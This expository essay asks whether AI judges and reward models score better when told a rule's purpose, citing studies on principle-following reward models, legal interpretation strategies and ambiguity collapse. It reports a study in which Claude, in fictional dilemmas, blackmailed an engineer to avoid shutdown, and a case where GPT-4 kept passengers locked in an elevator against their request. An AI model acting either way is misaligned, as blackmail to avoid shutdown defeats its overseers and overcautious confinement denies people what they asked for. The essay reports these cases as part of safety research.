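Most reward models learn one standard from people's past choices, and changing it usually means collecting new choices and training the model again. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built a model that reads its standard each time it scores something. They write the score as:

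S(P, Q, Xᵢ)

P is the principle, Q is the request and Xᵢ is one of the answers. The same model should score summary A higher if P favours brevity, and B higher if P favours complete information about costs.

The researchers trained the model by rewarding it for ranking answers correctly and for presenting its evaluation properly, with 85% of the weight on accuracy. Serious ranking mistakes reduced the reward more. For example, if the correct scores for three answers are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two reduces the reward more than swapping the last two.

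To test whether reward models could follow unfamiliar principles, Yu and colleagues set aside 50 principles and had ten language models write answers. Four leading models ranked the answers, and the researchers combined their rankings. Two people checked each combined ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted. Existing reward models adapted poorly to the unfamiliar principles, while their new model did much better.

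This is good evidence that a judge can change its standard on request. But the principles describe qualities of a text, such as an encouraging tone or clear language without jargon, so a judge can follow them without working out what a reader needs. Discarding rankings that either checker rejected probably also removed many cases where people would disagree about what a principle required.

### Reading a constitution like a statute

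He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the effect of purpose in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and asked five open models whether chatbot responses complied with them. The models read each rule either without guidance or with one of 12 strategies based on legal interpretation. These included a "narrow" strategy resembling textualism and a "broad" one resembling purposivism.

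The researchers measured disagreement with entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges that gave verdict y. If all five judges agree, D is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

Without guidance, the judges disagreed often. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the responses. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", that happened on more than 85% of them. Judges could easily split over a banana bread recipe, for example, which expresses no such desire but hardly conflicts with the idea behind the rule.

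He et al. also looked at responses for which the narrow and broad strategies produced opposite verdicts, which resemble hard cases. Without guidance, all five models usually sided with the broad reading, although this varied by rule. The formalism that Posner and Saran found in GPT-4o and GPT-5 may therefore depend on the kind of rule as well as the model.

On the five rules that caused the most disagreement, giving all the judges the same strategy usually made them agree more. But several strategies had this effect, so a shared method may matter more than attention to purpose. The broad strategy also told judges to look for a rule's purpose without telling them what it was. Because the responses had no correct verdicts, greater agreement doesn't show that the judges improved.

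The study's other experiment shows that agreement can be misleading. He and colleagues had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until different strategies led to the same verdict. Some small edits greatly reduced disagreement. Changing "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" cut average entropy from 0.337 to 0.016. But another method rewrote the same rule to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the new rule has almost nothing to do with the old one's purpose. The researchers had seven people check the revisions for changes in meaning and concluded that people should review any such rewrites.

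### The missing test

None of these experiments changes only whether the judge is told the purpose, and a published test that does is hard to find. Such a test would use the same model, summaries, base rubric and scoring method throughout, and vary only a short statement of the purpose added to the rubric.

| Addition | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | To provide a baseline |
| The true reason for the word limit | To measure the effect of purpose |
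| An irrelevant note of the same length | To check whether any extra text has the same effect |
| A false reason, such as a screen that cuts off long summaries | To check whether the judge uses what the reason says |
| A rule allowing 15 extra words to explain a charge | To check whether a more detailed rule works as well |

The person who set the word limit would supply the correct verdicts. The judge would almost certainly be using the purpose if the true reason improved its verdicts, the irrelevant note made no difference, and the false reason made it wrongly prefer A.

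The detailed rule might do just as well on summary B, so the researchers should include cases that the rule doesn't cover, such as a 205-word summary that uses its extra words to warn the tenant that the lease renews automatically. They should also include plenty of ordinary cases, because a judge that makes exceptions too often could make more mistakes overall.

### Teaching a model why

Some indirect evidence comes from models that act rather than judge. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in these tests after different kinds of training.

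| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

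In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so they were much less like the test. Yet they worked as well as about 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also scored best overall for avoiding misbehaviour on a broader automated assessment. Training on reasons therefore seems to have carried over to new situations better than training on cases like the test.

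The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons. The researchers produced the better examples by temporarily adding instructions about matters such as honesty, openness and deference to people, which may have changed the responses in other ways too. For the advice examples, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution. Misbehaviour was 19% without that step, but the rewriting could have improved both the advice and the reasons for it.

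The study also shows that a judge can apply its criterion correctly and still select poor training material. An AI judge had filtered the first set of examples to remove any in which the model took the unethical option, but training on them reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model, a kind of reward model, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in these situations.

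A lease judge might also benefit from training on verdicts that come with explanations. But a one-line reason in a prompt is a much smaller intervention than training on thousands of examples, and the study didn't test whether the trained models became better judges. Even a model that learns a set of principles may not adopt them. After training on documents about the constitution, models answered differently when asked what they believed than when asked what Claude believed.

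Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, cautions more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem when they trained directly on cases similar to those in the test. Their better methods are encouraging exceptions, but they tested these methods mostly on smaller models and in a limited range of scenarios.

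### What a stated purpose can cost

A written purpose gives the parties something else to argue about. If the rubric says the limit exists "so that the tenant reads all of it", A's defender can argue that many tenants stop reading at 200 words, and B's defender can reply that ten more words won't matter. A model in training could also learn to repeat the stated purpose in its summaries, which might sway the judge without helping the tenant.

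As in law, a broad aim also gives the judge more discretion. He and colleagues describe an exchange in which the older model GPT-4 controlled an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a person come to harm. After a passenger said that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and was still holding them inside eight hours later. A narrow rule about taking passengers to the floor they asked for would have served this couple much better.

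A stated purpose may also hide disagreement among the people it serves. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines "ambiguity collapse" as a model settling on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about the meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a new law prohibited because they depicted "sex acts". A yes-or-no answer doesn't show that the Bible is a borderline case.

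Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement among judges mainly as inconsistency. When five models disagree about whether a response benefits humanity, their disagreement may reflect a question on which reasonable people also disagree. Making the models agree would hide that question without answering it.

The lease summary could raise the same problem. The tenant wants to know the risks, the landlord wants a quick signature, and the letting agent wants something short enough to read aloud. All three can accept "under 200 words" without agreeing on why. If the developer gives the purpose as "to help the tenant find reasons not to sign", the landlord may object to the whole arrangement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that diplomats sometimes leave clauses vague so that states with different interests can sign the same agreement.

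People's aims can also change once they see some results. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab found that people revised their criteria as they read more AI outputs. A client might not realize that the early-exit penalty matters until a summary leaves it out, so a purpose written at the start may soon be out of date.

Leaving the purpose unstated doesn't avoid these choices, because the points in a rubric also favour some people over others. A tenant may find it harder to object to an unexplained number than to a stated aim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful, but they are most concerned when nobody can see or challenge the choice.

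### Letting people decide the hard cases

An AI judge could use the purpose only to find hard cases, and leave people to decide them. It would judge every case twice, first with the rule alone and then with the rule and its purpose. It would issue the verdict if the two matched and send the case to a person if they differed. The AI judge would then never depart from the rule's wording without human approval.

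We can roughly estimate how much this could help from the earlier calculation about courts. At the break-even point, the text-only judge and the purpose-aware judge each made about 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, but both were wrong in only ten. If the two runs behave like these judges, they will disagree in about 80 cases. A reviewer who decides all 80 correctly will leave only the ten shared mistakes, and one who gets a tenth of them wrong will leave 18.

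With the lease summaries, the first run would choose A and the second B, so the client would decide, perhaps in a few seconds. If the client says a few extra words are fine when they explain a charge, the developer can add this to the rubric, much as baseball turned Wes Curry's ruling into a written rule. The judge could then decide similar cases by following the rubric as written.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe another way to find cases for review, which Dave Wilner proposed for content moderation. The model applies several paraphrases of the same policy, and if the verdicts differ, people review the case and consider whether to clarify the policy. This should work well when the wording is unclear, such as when nobody has said whether "month-to-month" is one word or three. It would miss the problem with summary A, because 195 words is under the limit in every paraphrase. Comparing verdicts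 with and without the purpose could catch that problem, so a careful system might use both checks.

Neither check would catch a mistake that the model makes every time. People should therefore also review a random sample of cases where the verdicts matched, to estimate how many hard cases the system misses.

Review would be more expensive in training, where a judge may compare a million pairs of answers. At Lambert's prices, having people make every comparison would cost about $1 million or more. Two AI verdicts on each pair would cost less than $20,000, and sending 8% of the pairs to people would add about $80,000, or more if hard cases take longer. A developer could save that money by discarding the disputed pairs, but the model would never learn that B is better than A.

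A human reviewer can also hide a disagreement. If the tenant and the landlord want different things from the summary, a reviewer chosen by the landlord might always enforce the word limit. In such disputes, both sides should help choose the reviewer, and the reviewer should explain which aim prevailed so that the losing side can challenge the decision.
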